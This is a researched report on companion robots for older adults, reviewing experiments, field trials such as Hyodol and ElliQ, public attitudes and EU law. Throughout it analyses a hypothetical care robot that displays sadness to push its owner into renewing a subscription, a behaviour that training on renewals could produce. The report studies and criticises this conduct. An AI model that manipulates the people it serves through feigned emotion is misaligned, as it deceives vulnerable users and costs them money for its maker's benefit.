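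Some indirect evidence suggests that a robot's presence affects behaviour. In an experiment that Heimann Saadon and colleagues summarise, people could cheat for personal gain while alone, beside a robot or beside another person. They cheated less when a robot or a person was beside them. The robot did not need to say anything emotional to have this effect, but the comparison was with being alone, so a face on a screen might have had the same effect.

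Robots can also touch people, which apps cannot do. Guo, Fang and colleagues, in *Humanoid Robotic Touch for Social Regulation of Emotion*, found that when a humanoid touched people during a film, their positive emotions increased and their heart rates fell. It made little difference whether the robot gripped them or only made contact. The experiment was about comfort rather than persuasion, but it shows that a robot can influence feelings through touch. A robot that took its owner's hand while saying it would miss her might be harder to refuse than one that only said the words, though nobody appears to have tested this.

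A body might even make emotional persuasion less effective. Buracchio and colleagues note that emotional arguments have helped software without a body persuade people, and suggest that people may process social robots differently. Their own result is weak evidence for this, because they did not test a version of NAO on a screen and their experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. For now, the argument that a humanoid's body makes its emotions more persuasive is plausible but rests mostly on intuition.

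### Short sessions with little at stake

All of these participants met a robot only once, for between about two minutes and two and a half hours. This could bias the results in either direction. Novelty may make a robot's plea more startling than it would be after months of living with the robot, but nobody becomes seriously attached to a robot during ten minutes of simple tasks. Studies that follow older people and their robots for weeks can measure attachment better, but they are usually less controlled than laboratory experiments.

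Most participants were also students. The average age was about 23 in the experiments with the begging NAO, the lamps and the robot arm. An 82-year-old may be less familiar with robots, more polite to them or less willing to put up with them, and it is hard to predict which from the students' behaviour. The study with older adults had eight participants and no comparison group.

Hidden people operated the begging NAO, the lamps, the arm and the android, so these robots had better timing than their software could have managed. The NAO in the Turin experiment ran automatically, and the researchers had to exclude eight conversations, five because of technical faults and three because the robot had misread the student's emotions too often. A commercial care robot with the same faults might look sad at the wrong moment and lose its effect. But language models have become much better at conversation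 since most of these experiments, so a hidden operator may now be a reasonable stand-in for good software.

Participants also knew that they were in an experiment, and the cameras in the NAO study were in plain view. People who think someone is watching may be kinder to a robot, or may guess what the researchers hope to see, so they may act differently from an owner deciding alone at home.

Unlike her, none of these participants had money at stake. They volunteered or received small payments, gift cards or course credits, and nobody had to pay to keep a robot from appearing upset. The largest loss in any of the experiments was some chocolate coins, and the researchers gave every participant ten of those at the end.

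## Field trials and robots already living with older people

Field studies suggest that some older people become strongly attached to a robot within weeks, while others stay indifferent or lose interest. Hyodol, a talking doll in thousands of South Korean homes, is the most revealing product so far because its maker scripted it to seem dependent on its owner. No field study appears to have tested whether a robot's displays of sadness make people keep it.

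### Pepper in two retirement villages

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to the hypothetical case. The researchers took the humanoid Pepper to two retirement villages, where residents met it twice a week for four weeks. In each session, Pepper talked for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked a few questions.

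To appear happy, the emotional version of Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger gestures. To appear sad, it lowered its head and spoke more slowly, like the robot in the hypothetical case. The neutral version made none of these changes. The researchers kept the displays mild and matched them to what Pepper was saying, because they wanted to make the conversation more pleasant rather than to get something from the listener.

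The analysis covered 14 people, aged 61 to 90. Ten met the emotional Pepper for four sessions and the neutral one for the other four, in an order that varied. The four people in the control group met only the neutral Pepper.

The researchers had no direct measure of emotional deception, so they inferred it from questionnaires. If people rated the emotional Pepper as more intelligent or more of a social being, its displays might be misleading them. A separate nine-statement questionnaire measured attachment. Participants completed all the questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a final meeting without the robot.

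Pepper's displays of emotion made little measurable difference. The ten people who met both versions gave them similar ratings on every scale, including attachment. They saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did, but the researchers compared the groups on 13 scales of acceptance and perception. If the scales were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about half the time. Compared with the control group, the ten also agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", but after the last session they were more anxious about using the robot.

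Average attachment was low to medium and did not grow over the four weeks, although the researchers had expected it to. Two people, however, scored about 4 out of 5. Their scores were already high after four sessions and stayed high. Both had met the emotional Pepper, but so had most participants, so this may be a coincidence.

In the final interviews, three people called Pepper's emotions deceptive after the researchers explained what they meant by "deceptive". All three found the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Two of them were the most attached participants in the study. Recognising the illusion evidently did not prevent a strong attachment, which is one reason to doubt that disclosure alone would protect the woman in the hypothetical case.

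Four people said they would miss Pepper, although two of them had scored low on attachment. The researchers suggest that these two might miss the social occasion and the novelty rather than the robot. If so, asking customers whether they would miss a robot is a poor way to measure their attachment to it.

The study provides little evidence about isolated customers, because 13 participants had a spouse or partner and said they were not lonely. Each person also spent only about an hour in total with Pepper, listening to something like a lecture. Pepper never asked for anything, and nobody had to decide whether to keep it. With ten people, the comparison between the two versions could have detected only a large effect.

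Older people do not seem to find talking to a humanoid robot stressful, at least at first. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 people aged 70 or over talk once with a person and once with Navel, a 72-centimetre humanoid on wheels. A hidden operator selected the robot's replies from a script. Participants' stress levels did not differ significantly between the two conversations, and their heart rates were slightly lower with the robot. They were cognitively healthy volunteers in a one-hour laboratory session, so the result may not apply to people with dementia or to months of living with a robot.

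### Comfort, loneliness and novelty

Much of the case for companion robots depends on what an older person would have instead. During the pandemic, some people would otherwise have had no company, so a robot could hardly have deprived them of it. This is one of the arguments collected in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications. The review found potential benefits and hazards on most topics. A robot might make someone less dependent on carers, for instance, but more dependent on technology that can break. Deception appeared mostly as a hazard. The review lists these arguments without weighing them, and it does not estimate how large any benefit is.

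A small randomised trial of robot pets by Steven Albert and colleagues lasted four weeks and enrolled 50 older people living at home, 24 of them with dementia, along with their caregivers. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), half of the older people chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy at the start, and the others received one when the trial ended. Caregivers rated the older people's moods.

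The average score for positive emotions rose from 40.7 to 45.9 among people with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 among those still waiting. The two groups' changes differed by 7.3 points. Negative emotions declined slightly in both groups, with no difference between them.

These results are promising, but the caregivers knew who had a pet, and the researchers did not interview the older people. The group with pets also started three points lower, so part of its improvement may have been a return to its usual mood. The trial measured emotions rather than loneliness. It compared a robot pet with no pet, and the researchers suggest that a future trial compare one with an ordinary stuffed animal.

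A robot pet may also help without becoming a companion. Some people who did not play with theirs still showed it to visitors, talked about it and invited others to see what it could do. This suggests that a robot could improve someone's mood without saying it loves her, by giving her something to discuss with other people.

There are many studies of social robots in homes, but the evidence is mostly weak. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of people using a social robot at home or in supported housing, nearly all involving older adults. Only five were randomised trials. Two of these did not explain how people were assigned to groups, and in four it was unclear whether the people assessing the outcomes knew who had a robot.

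The review examined what helps or hinders the use of robots, so it does not combine the trials to estimate how robots affect loneliness. Many users report feeling less lonely. In one study it describes, every participant said that Hyodol had made them less lonely or less bored. These reports are worth taking seriously, but people may be polite about a robot that someone has given them, and their mood might have improved anyway. Robots probably comfort some lonely people, but nobody can say with confidence how many or how much.

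The comfort may not last, since Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found across the studies that people often lost interest in a robot once they knew what it could do, and then used it less. But seven studies pointed to benefits of longer use, while two found it a drawback. People spent between two days and four years with their robots, so a study's length probably affects its conclusion. A trial of a few weeks could overstate both a robot's benefits and people's attachment to it.

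As a robot's novelty fades, the company that makes it has a reason to keep changing how it behaves. Users in three of the studies wanted more varied behaviour or a robot that could learn and adapt, and either would make it easier for a display of sadness to emerge in training. The review's last search was in July 2024, so it covers few robots that converse through recent language models. People may tire of these robots more slowly because they can talk about almost anything.

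Poor performance, such as faulty speech recognition, also discouraged people from using the robot in 23 of the 39 studies. Treating a robot as a person or an animal helped users bond with it in 27 studies, but in 14 it also caused problems, such as expectations that the robot could not meet. People who think their robot understands them may be especially annoyed when it repeatedly mishears them.

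### ElliQ and the people who pay for it

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that looks like a small reading lamp, with a tablet and a camera beside it. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics has shipped a few thousand to older Americans since 2023, mostly through nonprofit organisations and state health departments, according to The Indian Express. Most people who live with ElliQ do not pay for it. Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State, received hers free because a regional nonprofit covered the annual subscription of about $700.

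Worrell began by correcting a firefighter who called the robot "her". ElliQ told Worrell that it was thrilled to meet her and had been worried about being delivered to the wrong house. This was partly a joke, but claiming to have been worried would put ElliQ at level 3 on Babel and colleagues' scale, among the robots that claim to have feelings. In the following days it kept speaking unprompted, offering games and jokes that she declined.

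Before it speaks, ElliQ estimates how likely its owner is to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100. Intuition's co-founder Dor Skuler calls this an availability score. The robot bases the score on what it observes, earlier conversations and the owner's habits. ElliQ talks if the score is high, but may only move slightly or pulse its light if the score is a little lower.

ElliQ then chooses among a few dozen goals for the owner's health, such as drinking enough, taking medication or staying in touch with people. It also uses what it remembers about the owner. In Skuler's example, it recalls that a stomach ache kept an owner awake while she was worrying about a friend, and asks whether coffee or a breathing exercise would help.

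A company could use the same predictions and memories to choose when a robot pleads with its owner and what it says. Nothing in Skuler's description suggests that Intuition does this or trains ElliQ to increase renewals, but owners can't easily check what goals the company has given their robots.

Skuler told potential investors that people in pilot programmes with health agencies in New York and Washington interacted with ElliQ 41 times a day on average, and that more than 90% reported feeling less lonely. These are the company's own figures, and without a comparison group they cannot show how much of the change ElliQ caused. Such frequent use could reflect either good company or dependence. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues did not identify ElliQ in any of the 39 home studies they reviewed, although they could not establish the exact robot model in three of them.

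Free provision also changes the hypothetical case, because a sad display aimed at Worrell would influence someone who does not decide whether to renew. The display could still affect renewal, since a nonprofit might be reluctant to take a robot away from a distressed widow. But one organisation decides for dozens of people at once, so the company would have far fewer renewal decisions to train on than if each owner paid. It would be more likely to train the robot on a proxy such as daily interactions, which it could also show to the organisation as evidence of success.

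### Hyodol, a doll that seems to need its owner

Hyodol comes closest to feigning sadness among the care robots already in use. It is a soft doll shaped like a young child, and its name combines the Korean word for devotion to one's parents with "doll". Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea (Malay Mail, *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness*, 2026). The doll reminds people to eat and take their medicine, and it talks with them using both scripts and ChatGPT.

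The company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote one of the first scripts for when an owner comes home. The doll calls her grandma, asks where she has been, says, "I waited for you all day," and then asks to come along next time. It also asks people, unprompted, to pat its head, hold its hand or share snacks that it cannot eat.

Kim says the company designed the doll to depend on its user because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them any more. De Freitas thinks AI companions engage this same desire to give care. For someone who misses being needed, the doll's dependence may be its most valuable feature.

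The greeting differs from the hypothetical robot's sadness because a person wrote it openly, the doll uses it whenever someone returns, and its stated aim is to make the owner feel wanted. It could still make her feel guilty about going out. But the doll also asks to come along, which could encourage her to leave the house, perhaps to take it to the market. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is more common.

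Fieldwork shows that people respond to the doll's expressions of distress. For *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024), researchers attended training sessions and installations from 2020 onwards and interviewed users, carers and company staff. During one visit, the doll told an 84-year-old woman, whom the paper calls Eun-Jeong, that it had had a nightmare. She answered, "It's okay, my dear. I am with you." She also knew that its mouth was stitched shut and that the voice came from a device inside.

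Eun-Jeong had been severely depressed when she received the doll, and her carer said that her face had brightened since. So a doll that expresses fear can prompt someone to comfort it even when she knows how it works, and the exchange may do her good. But Eun-Jeong's reply to the doll, like leaving NAO switched on, required no sacrifice.

People also help create the attachment. The company's instructor told welfare staff that owners could take up to three months to get used to the doll, and urged the staff to keep encouraging owners to accept it. Visiting carers suggest nicknames and clothes for the doll and tell new owners how much others have enjoyed theirs. Some institutions hold adoption ceremonies. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the bond comes from the doll's design and how much from a trusted carer's advice to treat it as a grandchild.

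The most detailed accounts of attachment come from Song (2022), who interviewed seven people aged 69 to 80 living alone. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) analyses the language these people used. Some disliked the idea at first. One man said he felt "suffocated", and a woman said she felt miserable. Later, one woman cut up an old dress so that she and her doll could match, and another took hers to the studio where she had her memorial portrait made, because it was like a son to her.

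One of the seven was uneasy about going out without the doll because it seemed to want to come too. Kim's greeting encourages this feeling, although the interviews cannot establish that it was the cause. Another woman felt "empty and fearful" when her doll was away for repair, because she missed its company and worried about facing an emergency alone.

Her worry was reasonable, because Hyodol can call for help. When another of the seven became violently ill one night, she pressed the doll's hand to alert her daughter, who rushed over. The mother now sleeps with the doll beside her.

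Jung and Kim do not regard these attachments as clinical dependence, but they warn that intimacy may make users unusually receptive to the doll's prompts, so that companionship gradually becomes persuasion. The interviewers selected people without close family support or pets, and attachment may be weaker among people with more company. The interviews therefore represent the average owner poorly, but they are more relevant than most studies to the isolated customers in the hypothetical case.

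A report in Dawn also described South Korean users who called Hyodol and other companion robots "human" or "family". But the more technically confident users in *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* were much less sentimental and treated Hyodol mainly as a connection to their carers. One man recorded a message on his doll saying that he wanted to die. Alarmed staff rushed to his home and found that he was out feeding pigeons. A social worker thought he had used the robot to get the attention of people who seemed too busy to talk to him.

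This man apparently wanted human company, but 78-year-old Bang Chun-ja told the news agency AFP that she prefers her doll to people. She went through a difficult divorce and years as a single mother, and says she never gets hurt when she is with the doll. The nurse who recommended it has seen such dolls ease depression among people living alone, but worries that families may visit less if they think a device is looking after their parents.

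Kim also says the company uses voice recordings internally to train the doll's chatbot. These recordings are some of the data a robot would need to learn which expressions of need keep people talking. There is no sign that the company trains the doll to do this, or that it uses customers' renewals in training.

### Humanoids in Chinese nursing homes

Humanoids have begun to work in care, mostly in institutions rather than private homes. In August 2026, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described several at the Shenzhen Nursing Home. One led residents in tai chi. Wukong, a small walking robot made by UBTECH, listened to a woman's story from her youth, then summarised her feelings and offered a few words of comfort.

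Another robot at the home, X Square 0755, is closer to a general-purpose humanoid in a caring role. It moves on wheels, delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes, tidies tables, and chats when someone wants to talk. The home's vice president says robots are playing a growing part in companionship and psychological counselling. She believes they reduce loneliness, but the newspaper gives no figures on residents' well-being, attachment or contact with other people.

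A shared robot in a nursing home may create less dependence than one in a private home. Staff and other residents are nearby, and losing the robot would not leave anyone without help. The institution also decides whether to keep it. However, a resident with dementia may be less able than a healthy customer to recognise that a robot's sympathy is simulated.

Manufacturers also want to sell lifelike humanoids to households. UBTECH claims that it has more than 10,000 pre-orders for its full-size U1 series, and that its AI model recognises over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy. An IDC analyst said that emotional value is becoming an important competitive advantage for companion robots, although large-scale use is still developing. If she is right, companies will have a growing incentive to make robots that are good at eliciting emotion as well as recognising it.

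### When the service ends

Government funding for Hyodol dolls usually lasts two fiscal years, according to *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, and the telecommunication and repair services stop when it ends. The welfare institution can then look for other money, leave people with a disconnected doll, or take the dolls back. Many users can't afford the fees themselves, so unlike the woman in the hypothetical case, who can decide to renew, they may lose a doll they love even if they want to keep it.

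Some owners who are strongly attached to the doll are reluctant to send it away for upgrades, cleaning or battery replacements, which can take about a week. Van Maris and colleagues were concerned about the possible effects of loss after only eight sessions with Pepper, so they gave participants a photograph of themselves with the robot and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. They thought it would be unethical to study attachment and then offer no further contact.

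The best-known shutdown affected children. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Its $799 robot Moxie, a companion for children aged about five to ten, needed remote servers to work. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and the company gave families a letter to help them explain it. Later that month, Embodied announced OpenMoxie, software that would let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a home computer.

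The videos show that some children were upset, but not how many or for how long, since parents had little reason to film a child who wasn't upset. They also suggest how a robot's display of sadness could work even when the user does not pay, because a child's tears may persuade a parent to renew a subscription. An older person's distress might influence an adult son or daughter in the same way.

In 2019 Jibo, an earlier home robot, told its owners that its servers would soon go offline, thanked them for having it around, said it had enjoyed their time together, and then danced. The farewell resembles the hypothetical robot's remark about missing breakfasts, except that Jibo's company was no longer trying to keep its customers. A scripted goodbye like this may comfort an owner or make the loss harder. If a robot said the same words a month before a renewal date, they would also help to sell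 the service.

### Small samples and private renewal records

The best study of a humanoid is too small to show whether strong attachment is common or rare among older people. Two of the 14 participants who met Pepper (14%) scored high. With so few people, the true share in similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. If a robot's sad display worked only on a small minority, a study of this size might not include any of them.

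Few of the robots in field studies are humanoids like those now going on sale. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues counted 20 studies of robots with a human-inspired appearance, but this category includes Hyodol and other dolls. Most general-purpose humanoids are too new for multi-year studies in homes, so the evidence on long-term attachment comes mainly from dolls, robot pets and tabletop devices.

Companies have better data than researchers. The Hyodol doll uploads a record of its interactions every ten minutes, and company staff check for unusual patterns. The company has reported that 73% of recipients kept using the doll, and business data indicated that about half of the institutions bought more after their first trial. These figures are the closest public equivalent to renewal rates, but they do not show whether any particular phrase made people or institutions keep the dolls. The company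 could test this by removing "I waited for you all day" from some dolls and comparing how many stayed in use. An outside researcher could not run that test without the company's help.

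## What older people, carers and the public say they would accept

People tend to disapprove when a robot pretends to have a feeling, but their opinion depends on who benefits. There appears to be no survey about a robot that looks sad so that its owner will keep paying. The closest evidence is an experiment about a robot that claims to be sore.

### A robot that pretends to be in pain

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 online participants one of three short stories based on the kinds of deception that Danaher distinguishes. In one, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker carry a couch and complains that it will be sore the next day. The worker is concerned, tells the robot to stop and asks a colleague to take over. The story states that the robot has no feelings. In another, a robot tells a woman with late-stage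 Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the third, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home.

| | Feigned pain | Lie to Maria | Secret filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval, from −100 to +100 | −39.3 | +22.7 | −74.6 |
| Participants who called it deceptive | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Participants who said it was not justifiable | 38 of 166 | 10 of 169 | 58 of 161 |
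| Participants who thought only the robot had deceived anyone | 123 of 166 | 132 of 169 | 32 of 161 |

People found the feigned pain about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigning. When the researchers asked how they would justify each behaviour, 98 of the 169 who read about Maria said that the lie spared her feelings or prevented harm. For the feigned pain, the most common justification was that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers, which 44 of 166 people gave.

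Rosero and colleagues suggest that the feigned pain may have seemed manipulative because another worker had to do the robot's share. The hypothetical care robot's behavior is harder to excuse because its show of sadness costs its owner money and benefits the company. It also hides its purpose, like the robot that filmed the guest. Participants might therefore have disapproved of it even more than of the feigned pain. But the stories differ in their settings and stakes, so we can't predict from the ratings how people would judge a different case.

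Twenty-three percent of people were unsure whether the feigned pain was deceptive, about the same as for the other two stories. The researchers had expected more uncertainty about the pain because philosophers disagree about simulated feelings.

Of the people who read the story about pain, only 21 said that the programmer or creator had also been deceptive, and 17 named Anita or other co-workers. One person named the researchers who had put the robot in the store. By contrast, 111 of the 161 people who read about the filming named the property's owner or manager. People may overlook a company's role when a display of feeling seems to come from the robot itself. However, people were asked who else had deceived someone, and a company can be responsible without deceiving anyone. People who read the companion app's needy plea were more willing to hold its maker liable when researchers asked them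 directly.

### Being deceived and deciding for a relative

People may be less tolerant of deception when they imagine being deceived themselves. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 825 American adults with an average age of 64. About 69% said they would be uncomfortable if they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. This includes 44% who said they would be very uncomfortable. The share who would be uncomfortable was 73% among people aged 65 or over and 64% among younger people.

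Women were less comfortable with the idea than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable. About a quarter of the participants reported memory problems and a fifth lived alone, but neither group differed detectably from the rest. So there is no sign that the people a company could most easily target would mind deception less, although living alone is only a rough guide to isolation. The participants belonged to a health research panel at an Oregon university. Nearly all were white and 42% had at least a master's degree, so other Americans may feel differently.

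Relatives may be more forgiving. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* describes a survey of 67 younger adults, of whom 20 (30%) raised an ethical concern when asked an open question. Participants most often mentioned reduced human contact and deception, but they often excused a problem if the robot soothed their relative or made life easier for the family. The 30% isn't comparable with Berridge and colleagues' 69%, because an open question only picks up concerns that people think of unprompted. Still, the survey suggests that a family might accept a robot's pretended affection because their mother seemed happier, though they would have less reason to accept pretended sadness if they noticed it.

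*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports that professional carers were uncomfortable that Pepper could simulate something so human. They particularly disliked the suggestion of giving it a loved one's voice, which they called fake and deceptive. Participants did not raise deception when discussing the other technologies in the study. Human form may make people more alert to deception, but the suggestion about the voice could also explain the difference.

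### One humanoid or several simpler machines

In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, a 2025 paper from the University of Washington, Radka, Layne and Cakmak compared humanoids with single-purpose machines. They showed 76 people in the United States and Britain AI-generated pictures of both kinds helping older adults with eight tasks, including dressing, taking medicine and climbing stairs.

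In the first of two studies, 18 of 40 people preferred several special-purpose robots overall, 15 preferred one humanoid, and seven were happy with either. Preferences varied by task: 22 chose the humanoid for dressing, but only 13 chose it for managing medication, while 23 chose a dedicated device for that task. In the second study, of 36 people, 58% put special-purpose robots first overall, and about a fifth considered humanoids unacceptable.

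Participants gave mostly practical reasons for preferring special-purpose robots, which they thought would be smaller, cheaper and more reliable. But separate machines would also be easier to give up one at a time.

Participants worried more about privacy with the humanoid, particularly when it helped with dressing, medication and stairs. One person said its blank black face was like a security camera. The questionnaire covered safety, trust, privacy and control, but not attachment or simulated emotion. The researchers told participants to assume that every robot had been extensively tested and approved by the American medical regulator, which probably made their answers more favourable.

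Radka and colleagues also asked six panellists with disabilities at a 2025 robotics workshop whether they would want a humanoid to help with everyday tasks. All six said no. They already used assistive robots at home, so their answers may be better informed than those of people looking at pictures, but six people are too few to represent disabled people.

Larger surveys also find resistance to robots as carers. The technology company Hexagon commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in late 2025, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules*. For heavy lifting, 68% of adults chose a robot over a human. Only 12% did for looking after children or people who are old or ill, the lowest figure for any task, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive reported. TechRadar reported that 27% of people preferred machine-like robots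 and 14% human-like ones, suggesting that most had no strong preference. Its article also includes a comment that people who reject a robot carer mostly say yes to a robot that would help someone stay at home longer. If that is right, people's answers could depend as much on how the question is worded as on the robot.

Older people are also more sceptical about artificial partners. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of the young adults thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. These were predictions about society, so they don't show how many respondents would want such a companion.

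### Where residents, relatives and staff disagree

In a nursing home, the people who choose a robot may want different things from the people who live with it. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk them there. They consulted five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders through interviews and group discussions. For each part of the robot's job, interviewees picked the three most important values from a set of 14 cards and explained their choices. Competence came up most often overall, followed by respect for individual needs, trust and safety.

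Everyone agreed that residents could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion before accepting a refusal. Caregivers and therapists already knew which approach worked with which resident, and they wanted the robot to tailor its tactics to each resident and adjust them to the resident's reactions. Staff wanted the robot to use this skill for residents' health, but a robot could also use it to benefit a company, and the robot in the hypothetical case would need it to secure renewals. One caregiver warned against misusing health information to motivate people.

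The groups also disagreed about privacy. Residents seemed willing to let the robot use facts about their hobbies or former jobs in conversation, but all three relatives objected to giving it information about the family. One resident trusted that anything said to the robot would stay confidential, whereas caregivers wanted it to report on residents' physical and psychological condition.

Residents wanted the robot to ask how they were and respond to their mood. Older people may therefore welcome a robot that appears to care about them but object to one that appears to need them. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that designers must prevent such emotional support from leading to attachment.

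A much larger Japanese survey also found differences between users and developers. Its 4,890 participants included older adults, families, caregivers and developers (Seibo, 2025, *Robots gain guarded acceptance in elderly care if safety and trust align*). People under 65, women and people familiar with robotics news were the most accepting. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that general openness to robots influenced willingness in both users and developers, but other factors differed between the two groups.

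### Whose interests the robot serves

Some people recognise the conflict of interest in the hypothetical case without being prompted about subscriptions. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held three sessions at the University of Cambridge about robots that coach people in well-being. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried one of two small robots, while the others watched a video. Everyone filled in a worksheet on ethical issues and then discussed them.

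One of the academics asked how users could know that a robot "has their best interests at heart". The academics said they would not use such a robot if their employer could see the data, because they would feel watched and might have to act as if they were well. They thought it might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot. If older people feel the same, they might trust a care robot more when a health service supplies it, even if a private company still controls how its software learns.

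One festival visitor, an engineer, considered a robot's cuteness a background concern, while two others who were not engineers said it helped them relate to the robot. Axelsson and colleagues worry that engineers who think this way may build cold robots that are hard to relate to. For relational risk, it may be worse that a designer who thinks appearance is unimportant may not notice how strongly it affects people.

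### Disapproval and response

People who object to simulated feeling may still respond to it. One festival visitor chose the smaller robot for its "really cute face", yet asked whether anyone should use human-like robots for well-being at all. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the older participants smiled for most of the session with the robot Navel, although participants rated it as less reliable than a human partner. They may have smiled out of politeness or amusement. In van Maris and colleagues' retirement-village study, everyone who called the robot Pepper deceptive had at least a medium attachment score.

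One nursing-home resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study preferred to walk back from therapy alone to avoid "burdening" the robot too much. This person considered the robot's needs without it having to look tired or sad. A display of sadness could exploit the same kindness, even in someone who had said in a survey that robots should not pretend to feel.

People may also be poor at predicting how a robot would affect them. In Berridge and colleagues' survey, which used ElliQ as one of its two examples, 69% thought that a talking companion would not make them feel less lonely. But ElliQ's maker says that more than 90% of people in its pilot programmes reported feeling less lonely. Those who accepted the robot may have been more open to one already, so the true gap between prediction and experience is probably smaller.

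If a company trained its robots to increase renewals, a woman who disapproved of her robot's displays of sadness but renewed anyway would count as a success.

### People missing from these studies

Most participants in these studies have never lived with a humanoid. They read a story, looked at pictures or spent a few minutes with a small robot. Radka and colleagues accept that a picture cannot convey what it is like to have a six-foot machine in the room, and that imagining the need for help with dressing is different from needing it every day. Attitudes could improve with experience, as they did among some Hyodol owners, or worsen if the robot kept making mistakes.

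These studies also provide little evidence of what people with dementia think of being deceived. Berridge and colleagues asked participants to imagine having dementia. Other research has looked at the people around the patient. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of deception by such robots, cites work on caregivers' views of robotic deception and on how hospital staff use truth and deception. Interviews can include people with milder impairments. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of a companion robot based on a language model, with 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants valued the robot's company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact. People with advanced dementia may be unable to answer such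 questions, and an answer they gave years earlier may not match what comforts them now.

Researchers have also paid little attention to manipulation. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on values in social robotics from 2006 to 2023. It classified 24 under healthcare, one under manipulation and one under attachment. All the papers were by researchers working in North America or Western Europe, although many of the care robots now in use are in East Asia.

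*Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student working at the University of Manitoba, is running a study with seniors on what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets it holds, when its owner dies.

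## What the law says about a robot that feigns sadness

Laws in the European Union, China and the United States could all apply to the company in the hypothetical case, but they differ in what someone would have to prove against it. China has prohibited emotional manipulation by human-like AI services since July 2026, but the fines are low. The EU bans manipulative AI and can fine companies millions of euros, but only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. American state laws on AI companions mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, which the 82-year-old woman in the case already knows.

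### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

*Article 5* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. All of these conditions must be met for the ban to apply, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The same rule applies whether the AI system runs on a phone or in a robot.

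The woman can see the lowered head and hear the words, so the display is not subliminal. For the ban to apply, the display would have to count as purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and the company could argue that nobody can purposefully do what nobody planned. But requiring a plan would make the words "or the effect" in the ban nearly redundant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could stay within the law by never checking what its training had produced. A court could still disagree, though the company's argument would weaken once an engineer noticed why renewals had risen.

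The company's own records could show that the display changes behaviour, as in the invented example with 1,000 customers. Proving that it changed one woman's decision is much harder. In that example, 95 isolated customers renewed after seeing the display, and about 80 of them would have renewed anyway, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is 15 in 95, or about 16%. On these figures alone, a court could not find it more likely than not that she renewed because of the display. However, the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour, so a regulator could rely on the pattern across customers.

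Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. *Recital 29* on the European Commission's website, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, covers serious effects on psychological health and financial interests, including harm that builds up over time and harm the company didn't intend. At NEO's subscription price, six unwanted months would cost the woman about $3,000, and five unwanted years nearly $30,000. But her loss would be smaller than the fees, because she would get tablet reminders, help with fetching and some company. Her guilt at breakfast may fall well short of damage to her psychological health. Under the recital, ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. The company would presumably argue that its robot's sadness is like a gym's email telling departing members it will miss them.

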